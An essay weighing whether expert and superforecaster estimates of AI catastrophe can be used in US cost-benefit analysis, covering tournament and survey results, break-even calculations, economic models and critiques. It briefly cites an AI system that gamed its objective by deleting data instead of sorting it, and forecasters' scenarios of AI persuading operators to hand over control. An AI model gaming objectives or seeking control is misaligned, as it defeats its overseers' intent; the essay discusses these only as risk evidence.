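# Can expert and superforecaster estimates of AI catastrophe be used in cost-benefit analysis?

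## What experts and superforecasters were asked, and what they answered

Government agencies use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a rule is worth its cost. They put a money value on each outcome of the rule, weight it by its probability, and compare the total with what the rule costs. For most hazards, they can estimate the probabilities from past cases. Cars and pesticides, for example, harm enough people every year that old records are a fair guide to the following year. AI catastrophe, an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of people die within five years, has no past cases, so anyone who wants a probability for it has to use elicited probabilities, which researchers obtain by asking people for their judgement.

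Most of the estimates come from domain experts, whom researchers chose for their knowledge of AI, and superforecasters, generalists who have forecast accurately in the past, mostly on short-run questions about politics and economics. Both groups answered the same questions in a large 2022 tournament. The experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

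### The number a regulator needs

In its simplest form the calculation is:

net benefit = (reduction in probability × loss avoided) − cost of the rule

When the loss is mostly deaths, agencies convert it to money using the value of a statistical life, which is the most an agency will pay for small risk reductions that together should prevent one death. For example, a rule that removes a one-in-100,000 risk of death from each of 100,000 people prevents one death on average. Nobody knows in advance whose death that will be, and the figure is not a price for any particular person's life.

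Sometimes an agency can estimate a rule's cost and the loss it would avoid by preventing a catastrophe, but not how far the rule would lower the risk. It can then use break-even analysis, dividing the cost by the loss to find the risk reduction at which the net benefit is zero. The agency still has to judge whether the rule could plausibly achieve that reduction. A rule can't reduce a risk by more than its current level, so if the risk is 0.4%, a reduction of a full percentage point is impossible.

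Otherwise, the level of risk is the wrong input, because the formula uses the change in risk that a rule produces. A rule that leaves a 12% risk at 12% has not reduced it, while a rule that lowers a 0.4% risk to 0.3% has reduced it by a tenth of a percentage point. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes how one might elicit the change directly. Forecasters estimate the probability of the bad event as things stand, then estimate it again assuming the government adopts the policy immediately and all else is equal. The difference between the two estimates is the change.

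The word "immediately" matters because an ordinary conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that something else happens, mixes the effect of a policy with the circumstances that lead to it. Someone may believe that mask mandates save lives and still predict more deaths in a year with a mandate, because governments impose mandates when an epidemic is bad. The headline questions in the tournament and surveys below asked how large the risk is, and in some cases how large it would be if AI advanced quickly. None of them asked how a rule would change that risk.

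### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. These were almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, as the working paper reports. A summary that the institute wrote with Hadshar reverses these numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI.

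The experts covered AI, biological threats, nuclear war and climate change, and only about thirty of them were AI experts. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000 to people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist and research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that about 500 people applied, that research assistants judged who counted as an expert, and that the result was in many ways a convenience sample. Readers discussing the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures from the report showing that about 42% of the experts had attended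 a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Participants worked through four stages on an online platform:

- Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
- Superforecasters then joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts, to discuss and revise.
- The organisers merged these into mixed teams, and everyone could revise again.
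- Each team finally read the forecasts of other teams and updated if it found something new.

At every stage participants also explained their reasons in writing, producing more than five million words in all. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash. For short-run questions, the institute set aside money to pay out in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, a formula that on average rewards forecasters most for reporting what they believe.

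Rewarding forecasters for accuracy once the outcome is known does not work for questions about 2100, because nobody will take more care today over a small bonus payable in 78 years, and extinction would leave nobody to collect it. For the long-run questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. In the version Karger and colleagues proposed, the organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two independent teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the square of the error.

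Rewarding forecasters for giving the same answer can produce careful estimates rather than guesses if they know that at least one of them will do the work. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must each estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all write zero, copy 100 million from a quick search, or do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. Each of these outcomes is stable because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one player always does the modelling, they have to do it too to match that player's answer, so 500 million becomes the only stable outcome.

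The argument also assumes that careful people will expect other careful people to reach the same answer. This looks doubtful for AI risk, because the XPT's two groups were still far apart after reading each other's arguments. The method also gives a forecaster who suspects the other team of bias a reason to copy that bias, and one with private information a reason to ignore that information. The proposed remedies are to recruit people with good track records and to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

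Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a trial that split 1,500 members of the public into three groups. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for predicting the truth, and both groups were more accurate than people with no accuracy incentive. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the trial could only use questions that resolved soon enough for the answers to be checked.

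In the XPT, each participant gave three numbers for a long-run question: their own probability, a prediction of the superforecasters' answer, and a prediction of the experts' answer. The reciprocal score applied to the two predictions. The medians people usually quote are of participants' own probabilities, and participants were not paid for the accuracy of those. Still, much more thought went into them than into answers to an ordinary survey.

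The summary with Hadshar gives these medians for AI, with "extinction" covering both human extinction and a fall in the population below 5,000:

| Event caused by AI | Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
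| Extinction (population below 5,000) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The familiar factor of eight between experts and superforecasters is for extinction by 2100. For catastrophe by 2100, the factor is between five and six. The gap is much wider over shorter periods. For 2030, the experts' estimate is 35 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 200 times for extinction. A regulator who counts only the next few years therefore faces a larger relative disagreement than one who looks to 2100, though the probabilities are smaller.

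These figures are easy to confuse with the tournament's estimates for catastrophe and extinction from any cause, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The superforecasters' median estimates for any cause by 2100 were 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, and the experts' were 20% and 6%. The expert medians include experts from all fields, not just AI. Karger himself gave 6% and 1% as the AI extinction figures at one point in the interview, after correctly quoting 3% and 0.38% earlier. Using 6% and 1% for AI extinction in a cost-benefit analysis would double the experts' estimate and nearly triple the superforecasters'.

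Experts and superforecasters gave virtually the same estimate, about 0.004%, for the probability of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroid impacts. This is evidence against the idea that experts exaggerate all small probabilities. Historical data exist for these natural risks. The two groups disagreed on risks that lack such data, and the gap in percentage points was largest for AI.

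Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other during four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the private first round to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times, and the superforecasters had moved away from the experts' view. Karger was reluctant to attribute even the experts' shift to persuasion, since news during those months could have caused it.

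Attrition also makes the results harder to interpret, because about half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger guessed that the people who left would not have changed their minds much anyway. More time does not seem to produce agreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a follow-up with 22 people whom the organisers picked because they disagreed. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and, by Karger's account, came to understand each other's arguments well, but their views converged very little. Events have not settled the disagreement so far, since experts and superforecasters scored nearly the same on the XPT's short-run questions,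 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Part of the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates comes from disagreement about how capable AI will become, not only about how dangerous it would be. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply substitute for all human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. When participants were asked instead to assume a year of economic growth above 15%, the medians were 1% and 3%. The experts' median was therefore about six times the superforecasters' under the first assumption and three times under the second, compared with about nine times originally. This evidence is too weak for a regulator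 to rely on heavily, because only 23 experts answered and the follow-up question asked about human extinction without repeating the tournament's detailed definition.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The other much-quoted figure, a 5% chance of extinction or something comparably bad, comes from surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran these surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The first two drew on two venues, and 738 people answered in 2022. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to around 20,000 researchers from six venues and heard back from 2,778, a response rate of 15%.

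Because 85% of the researchers invited did not answer, those alarmed about AI may have been more likely to reply. Grace, in *FAQ*, gives some reasons to think this does not explain the result. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, the organisers paid respondents, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The most useful evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This makes it hard to attribute the figure to a committed minority, though it does not rule out every bias.

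The 5% figure is the median probability respondents gave to "future AI advances causing human extinction" or some "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 people answered this version, and the median was the same as in 2022. A second version, limited to the next 100 years, also had a median of 5%. A third version covered only outcomes that result from human inability to control advanced AI. Its median was 10%, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it.

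The AI Impacts results are not directly comparable with the XPT's. The main AI Impacts question has no deadline, and it counts permanent disempowerment, which everyone might survive. The XPT's extinction question has fixed dates and a population threshold, and its catastrophe question counts only deaths. AI Impacts respondents also spent only about 15 minutes on the whole survey and did not discuss it with anyone. Their 5% is close to the XPT experts' 3%, but for these reasons that is weak evidence that the two groups agree. An agency that wanted to value lives saved would also have to decide how much of the 5% involves deaths, because the answers do not separate deadly outcomes from disempowerment that everyone survives.

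The estimate also depends on which average is used. The mean answer to the main question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024. As of June 2026, Grace's page on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon".

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most recent panel figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025 and plans to run for three years (*Introducing LEAP*). It surveys superforecasters, the public and 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

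Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered AI catastrophe, again with the threshold of 10% of people dying within five years. Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, the median expert put the probability at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also reports the experts' estimates under two scenarios for AI progress to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

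| Experts' median for AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts were asked about a world in which AI progress turns out to be slow, perhaps because of technical limits. They were not asked about one in which a government slows it down, which is a different situation. As the mask example shows, the eight-point difference between 2% and 10% is therefore not an estimate of the benefit of a rule that slows AI down.

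It is harder to say whether the gap between experts and superforecasters has persisted, because the text of the institute's highlights gives catastrophe medians only for the experts. It does compare the groups on a much smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance and experts 62%. So superforecasters are not sceptical of AI harm in general, but this shows little about the gap on catastrophe, where the dispute has been over whether harm could reach such a scale.

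In 2022 the XPT's AI experts gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050, and in 2026 LEAP's gave 2%. This drop does not show that experts became less worried. The XPT's thirty AI experts had volunteered for months of argument about existential risk, while LEAP's panel is much larger and has a different mix of professions. LEAP's respondents were also forecasting over a shorter period.

Some AI researchers gave higher personal figures in autumn 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, the Center for AI Safety reported in "AISN #81" (September 2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

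## The case for putting the estimates into a cost-benefit analysis

People who want agencies to use elicited probabilities argue that a regulator has to rely on some probability, even if it never states one. Suppose an agency rejects a $20 billion rule that would halve the risk of AI extinction. If it values the loss at $3.4 quadrillion, as in the example below, that decision makes sense only if it thinks the risk is under about 0.0012%, roughly 300 times lower than the superforecasters' median for 2100. On this view, the agency should state the probability its decision implies so that other people can dispute it.

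Supporters also argue that the estimate often needn't be accurate. They say even the lowest serious estimate is high enough to justify many rules, so the agency can act without deciding which estimate is right.

Karger argues that a reference set of probabilities also makes policy disagreements easier to work through. For example, two officials who disagree about a licensing scheme could work out whether it passes a cost-benefit test at probabilities of 0.38% and 3%. They might find that it passes at both, or that they disagree about whether licensing would prevent anything. Without common numbers, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the size of the risk or the effect of the policy.

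### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the case with methods US agencies already use for traffic and pollution. They deliberately give no weight to people who might live in the far future, because they think an argument that did would justify extreme costs to people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would never accept it.

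They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years to show that the risk is significant: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three risks are independent and constant over time, the combined risk is 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

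The cost-benefit calculation itself is short:

- The US government pays for a package of measures against all three hazards, at a cost of less than $400 billion over ten years.
- The package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.
- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so among 330 million Americans this saves about 181,500 lives on average.
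- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion.

So the package passes a cost-benefit test even on conservative inputs. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. Using that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

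Ord's probabilities don't appear in those five steps. They make it plausible that there is enough risk to reduce, but the result depends on the 0.1-point reduction, which Shulman and Thornley assert rather than derive. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, differing only in the things we are uncertain about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That may well be right, but it's a judgement about policy that none of the surveys tested. On Shulman and Thornley's conservative inputs, the package costs more than it is worth if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

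The calculation also shows less about AI than it first appears to, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, and most of the rest is for biological threats. They also give a separate argument for the pandemic measures. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 comes about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the US around $16 trillion, so they argue that it would be worth spending $32 billion a year to cut the annual risk by 0.2 percentage points. That argument relies on an observed frequency, not a forecast of something unprecedented. There is no equivalent argument for AI, and they call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

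### Jones's model of optimal spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Jones asks how much would be worth spending, rather than whether one package passes a cost-benefit test. Jones begins with a comparison to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

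In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time extinction risk. The best division satisfies:

share spent on safety ÷ share consumed = responsiveness of the risk to spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

Jones first tries rough lower bounds. If spending 1% more on reducing the risk lowers it by 0.01% of its level, the risk is 1%, and a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, then the optimal amount to spend is 1.8% of GDP.

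The full model has a baseline risk of 1% over ten years, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With these inputs, Jones found an optimum of 15.8% of GDP a year. He then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and varying the other main inputs. The optimum averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right figure was at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

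These percentages look too high on Jones's own inputs. In the baseline case, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, but the spending comes to about $134,000, four times as much. The cause seems to be mismatched units. The model treats the decade as one period, so the cost is a share of ten years' income, but it values remaining life in single years of consumption. Even 1% of GDP a year would cost about $8,500 per person over the decade, for a reduction worth around $3,300.

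The simpler point about willingness to pay still holds. A measure that reliably cut everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10,000 per person, or $3.4 trillion for the whole country. But the model doesn't establish that spending would achieve such a reduction at a reasonable price. On Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that the same amount would lower it by 0.1 points, over twenty times as far. They consider a different set of hazards, which may explain some of the difference, but neither paper has data on how effective AI safety spending is.

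In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is nothing if the baseline risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. The superforecasters' median estimate for AI extinction by 2050 was lower still, at 0.03%. So the claim that even the lowest serious estimate is high enough to justify spending is false in this model, though it may still hold for particular measures that are cheap and effective.

### A worked example

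Break-even analysis lets an analyst start without guessing how effective a rule is. If 340 million US lives are valued at $10 million each, extinction is a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The analyst can then compare a rule that costs $20 billion in total, perhaps for testing and reporting, with a restriction on AI development that costs $10 trillion, about a third of a year's US GDP.

The cheap rule costs $20 billion, so it breaks even if it lowers the risk of a $3.4 quadrillion loss by 0.0006 percentage points. That is 0.15% of the superforecasters' 0.38% risk estimate, or 0.02% of the experts' 3%. The restriction breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.29 points, which is 77% of the superforecasters' estimate, or 10% of the experts'.

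This treats a death in 2075 as if it happened today. Agencies normally discount future benefits. At 3% a year, a dollar of benefit 50 years from now counts for 23 cents. At 7%, the other rate US agencies commonly use, it counts for about 3 cents.

| Measure | Discount rate | Break-even cut in risk (percentage points) | Share of superforecasters' 0.38% | Share of experts' 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
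| $20 billion rule | None | 0.0006 | 0.15% | 0.02% |
| | 3% | 0.0026 | 0.7% | 0.09% |
| | 7% | 0.017 | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| $10 trillion restriction | None | 0.29 | 77% | 10% |
| | 3% | 1.3 | More than all of it | 43% |
| | 7% | 8.7 | More than all of it | More than all of it |

At a 3% discount rate, the restriction fails the cost-benefit test on the superforecasters' figure even if it removes the risk completely. On the experts' figure, it passes if it removes a bit under half of the risk. At 7% it fails on both figures, so the choice of discount rate can matter more than the choice between the two groups. The discounted rows somewhat overstate the thresholds, because agencies usually raise the value of a statistical life as incomes grow, which offsets part of the discounting. The example also leaves out people outside the United States, and counting them would lower all the thresholds.

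An agency has to choose between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates only when a measure's cost falls between the benefits they imply. Suppose a rule removes 1% of whatever risk there is. Without discounting, it is worth up to $129 billion on the superforecasters' estimate and about $1 trillion on the experts'. It would pass on both estimates if it cost $20 billion and fail on both if it cost $10 trillion. Few testing or reporting rules would cost enough to fall between the two values, but a serious restriction on AI development easily could.

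If an agency counts only extinction by 2030, however, the disagreement does decide whether the $20 billion rule is worth its cost. To break even, the rule would need to remove about 3% of the risk on the experts' estimate of 0.02%, but six times the entire risk on the superforecasters' median of 0.0001%.

### Nobody asked what a rule would achieve

The main objection to the example is that the surveys give only the level of risk, so the analyst still has to estimate how much the rule would change it.

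Supporters can reply that break-even analysis makes this judgement easier. An official who doesn't know whether a testing rule would remove 1% or 10% of the risk may still be confident that it would remove more than 0.15%. A rule also can't remove more than the total risk estimated in the survey, and in the example this limit is enough to rule out the restriction on the superforecasters' number at 3%.

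I think this reply works for some rules, but a very low threshold is easy to meet with speculation. A rule with a 1% chance of cutting the risk by a fifth, and no effect otherwise, lowers it by 0.2% on average, which is enough to pass. But if the rule also has a 1% chance of raising the risk by a fifth, say by pushing development to less careful companies, the expected benefit is zero. Supporters can always think of a way the rule might reduce the risk, and opponents can think of a way it might increase it. An agency would need some evidence of how the rule would affect the risk, such as how often testing finds dangerous behaviour and what developers then do about it.

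Karger and colleagues' method, in which forecasters estimate the risk with and without an immediate policy, could be used to estimate how much a specific rule would change the risk. The answer would still be a judgement, but it would be about the missing quantity that a cost-benefit analysis needs.

### What slower progress would cost

A restriction on AI also has costs that don't show up in anyone's compliance budget, because it may delay useful things. Wave 10 of LEAP, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, asked about these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the experts' median forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress to 2030:

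| Outcome | Recent level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Under rapid progress, the median expert also expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Growth in developing economies is expected to stay near 6%, and several respondents thought AI could block the usual move from low-productivity work into manufacturing. In both scenarios, forecasts of global life satisfaction rise only slightly, from 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040.

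Economic growth on this scale makes a $10 trillion cost easy to imagine. If a restriction held US growth at 2% instead of 5% for one year, the economy would be about 3% smaller, a loss of roughly $900 billion a year at its present size. If the country never made up the lost growth, the losses would pass $10 trillion in about eleven years.

As with the Wave 9 forecasts of risk, however, the difference between the columns is not the effect of a regulation. A rule that delays rapid progress by a year would lose roughly a year of the benefits, rather than permanently lowering life expectancy by ten years. Some benefits also depend on more than AI. Many respondents doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much about these three diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the deaths high.

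If an analyst assumes that a restriction would lower the chance of catastrophe by the full eight-point gap between Wave 9's slow and rapid forecasts, they should, for consistency, also assume that it would cause all the lost health and growth. Neither assumption would give a good estimate of the restriction's effects.

How much the lost growth matters depends partly on whether people keep benefiting from more wealth without limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who weighs growth from AI against the risk of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption levels off, the planner spends heavily to reduce even a low risk, and may prefer not to develop transformative AI when some risk is unavoidable. If the benefit has no upper limit, a rich enough future can outweigh the chance of extinction. The planner would still pay a lot for safety in that case,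 which suggests that the argument for funding safety research depends less on this assumption than the argument for holding AI back does.

### What US practice allows

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, tells agencies how to do cost-benefit analysis in Circular A-4. It finished a major revision in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered it to revoke that version and reinstate the one from September 2003 (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). *Guidance Is Not Enough*, an article in the Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis, confirms that the administration rescinded the revision, so the 2003 text is in force.

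The OMB's 2003 circular allows agencies to use experts' probability estimates. For rules with annual effects above $1 billion, agencies must do a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. Where data are missing, the OMB recommends asking experts for probability distributions and combining them with other evidence in simulations. It recommends break-even analysis when an agency cannot quantify an important benefit or cost. If scientific uncertainty is too great for probabilities, the agency may present several scenarios without saying how likely each one is.

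The circular lacks a clear method for a case like AI extinction. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls the OMB's guidance since 2003 vague on catastrophic outcomes whose probabilities analysts cannot quantify with reasonable confidence. An agency could probably report its results under both the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates without violating the circular, but it would find little guidance there on what to do if the results conflicted.

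Asking experts has a good precedent. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to know how many deaths it could prevent by reducing fine particles in the air, since prevented deaths made up 85% to 95% of the monetary value of the benefits from reducing air pollution. In 2002 the National Research Council recommended formally eliciting expert judgment where the data were limited or conflicting. The EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) describes the result.

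Other scientists nominated the 12 participants: eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one physician. Each expert received a book of reference material, attended a workshop and sat for an interview of about eight hours. The interviewers asked how much annual adult deaths in the United States would fall if the average concentration of fine particles fell by one microgram per cubic metre. They asked each expert for a full range of values and graphed the answers on the spot so that the expert could correct them. At a second workshop, the experts saw everyone's answers without names attached. They could then revise their own in private if they explained why, and four did.

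The experts' median answers ranged from 0.7% to 1.6%, so the highest was a little over twice the lowest. Ten of the 12 gave at least a 90% chance that the particles cause deaths, and the other two gave 70% and 35%. In a simplified benefits analysis, no single expert shifted the combined estimate by more than 8%.

The careful interviews helped, but two other things made these answers usable. The EPA asked for the effect of a change in pollution, so once it knew how far a rule would cut pollution, it could value the rule. And the experts were interpreting the same evidence, mainly long-running studies of people in more and less polluted cities. The XPT organisers also worked hard on their tournament, but they asked for a level of risk, and the participants had no comparable studies.

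*Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) reports that all six outside reviewers thought highly of the EPA's work. Warner North still wanted more research before anyone applied the results widely, and would have added a well-known sceptic to the panel. Douglas Crawford-Brown did not think subjective judgement should be the only basis for describing uncertainty, even on a question with this much data.

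## The case that the estimates are too unreliable, and what could replace them

Forecasters of AI extinction have no evidence comparable to the EPA's pollution studies. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude that governments should not base policy on these forecasts. The two computer scientists object to a government using the forecasts to restrict what people may do, but not to academics making them or companies using them.

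They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past events, by calculating from a reliable theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust their judgement. They think all three fail for AI extinction.

### Past events

An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, such as drivers in the same city. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

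Law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, answers that the separate parts of an AI catastrophe do have precedents. AI already outperforms people in narrow domains. Some systems have done things their designers never wanted, like one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. Humans have also driven many less capable species extinct. Tokson says forecasters can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the results.

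These precedents are good reasons to take the risk seriously, but they don't produce a dependable number, because multiplying probabilities also multiplies their errors. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. Silver probably overlooked that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next.

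Even plentiful data may not support a reliable estimate of extinction risk. titotal took a dataset of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern, and extended that pattern to an attack that kills everyone. This gave a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight deviation from the pattern could make the estimate a thousand times lower. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and those deaths provide little evidence about future systems.

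A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, defended forecasts of events without clear reference classes. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, when news outlets were still publishing confident articles on both sides. This is a fair example of useful judgement about an unusual event, but the forecasters could watch troops gather and learned the outcome within months.

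So a weaker version of the premise holds. Past events can make AI extinction seem more or less likely, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether the probability is 0.38% or 3%.

### Theory

Physical theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from their sizes and frequencies. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

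No equivalent calculation exists for AI catastrophe. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and it does not cover whether people would lose control of such an AI.

None of the replies supplies a theory, so this premise stands. A reader commenting on the essay added that scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them, but AI has no obvious equivalent, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A theory of AI extinction would therefore have to predict what companies and governments will do as well as what the technology can do.

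### Judgement, and what a government owes its citizens

That leaves the forecasters' own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that XPT participants gave and found mostly speculation, for example that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or that it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. The estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

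The form of the question can matter even more. titotal quotes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates, whose median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2% when they answered in percentages. The institute then gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Experts' and superforecasters' answers may depend less on the question's form than the public's do. Still, the public's original 2% looked reasonable next to the experts' 3%.

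Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that a government has to justify a restriction to the people it disadvantages. If it bans open releases of AI models, it must explain why to the companies and researchers who wanted to use them, and citing forecasters' beliefs isn't enough. They also say the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

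Tokson objects that this principle would invalidate much existing law, since governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification using rough estimates. He is right about the strong version, but it is hard to dispute a weaker one, that the greater the burden a rule places on people, the more reason an agency should give beyond a number. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that most probabilities people hear, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, come from an established method. People will assume the same of an AI researcher's 20%, so an agency that quoted the experts' 3% without explaining where it came from would mislead them.

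The Metaculus employee is right that giving up numbers makes communication worse, because people understand words like "negligible" very differently. But people also interpret numbers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They say that is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic.

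### Whether a track record could help

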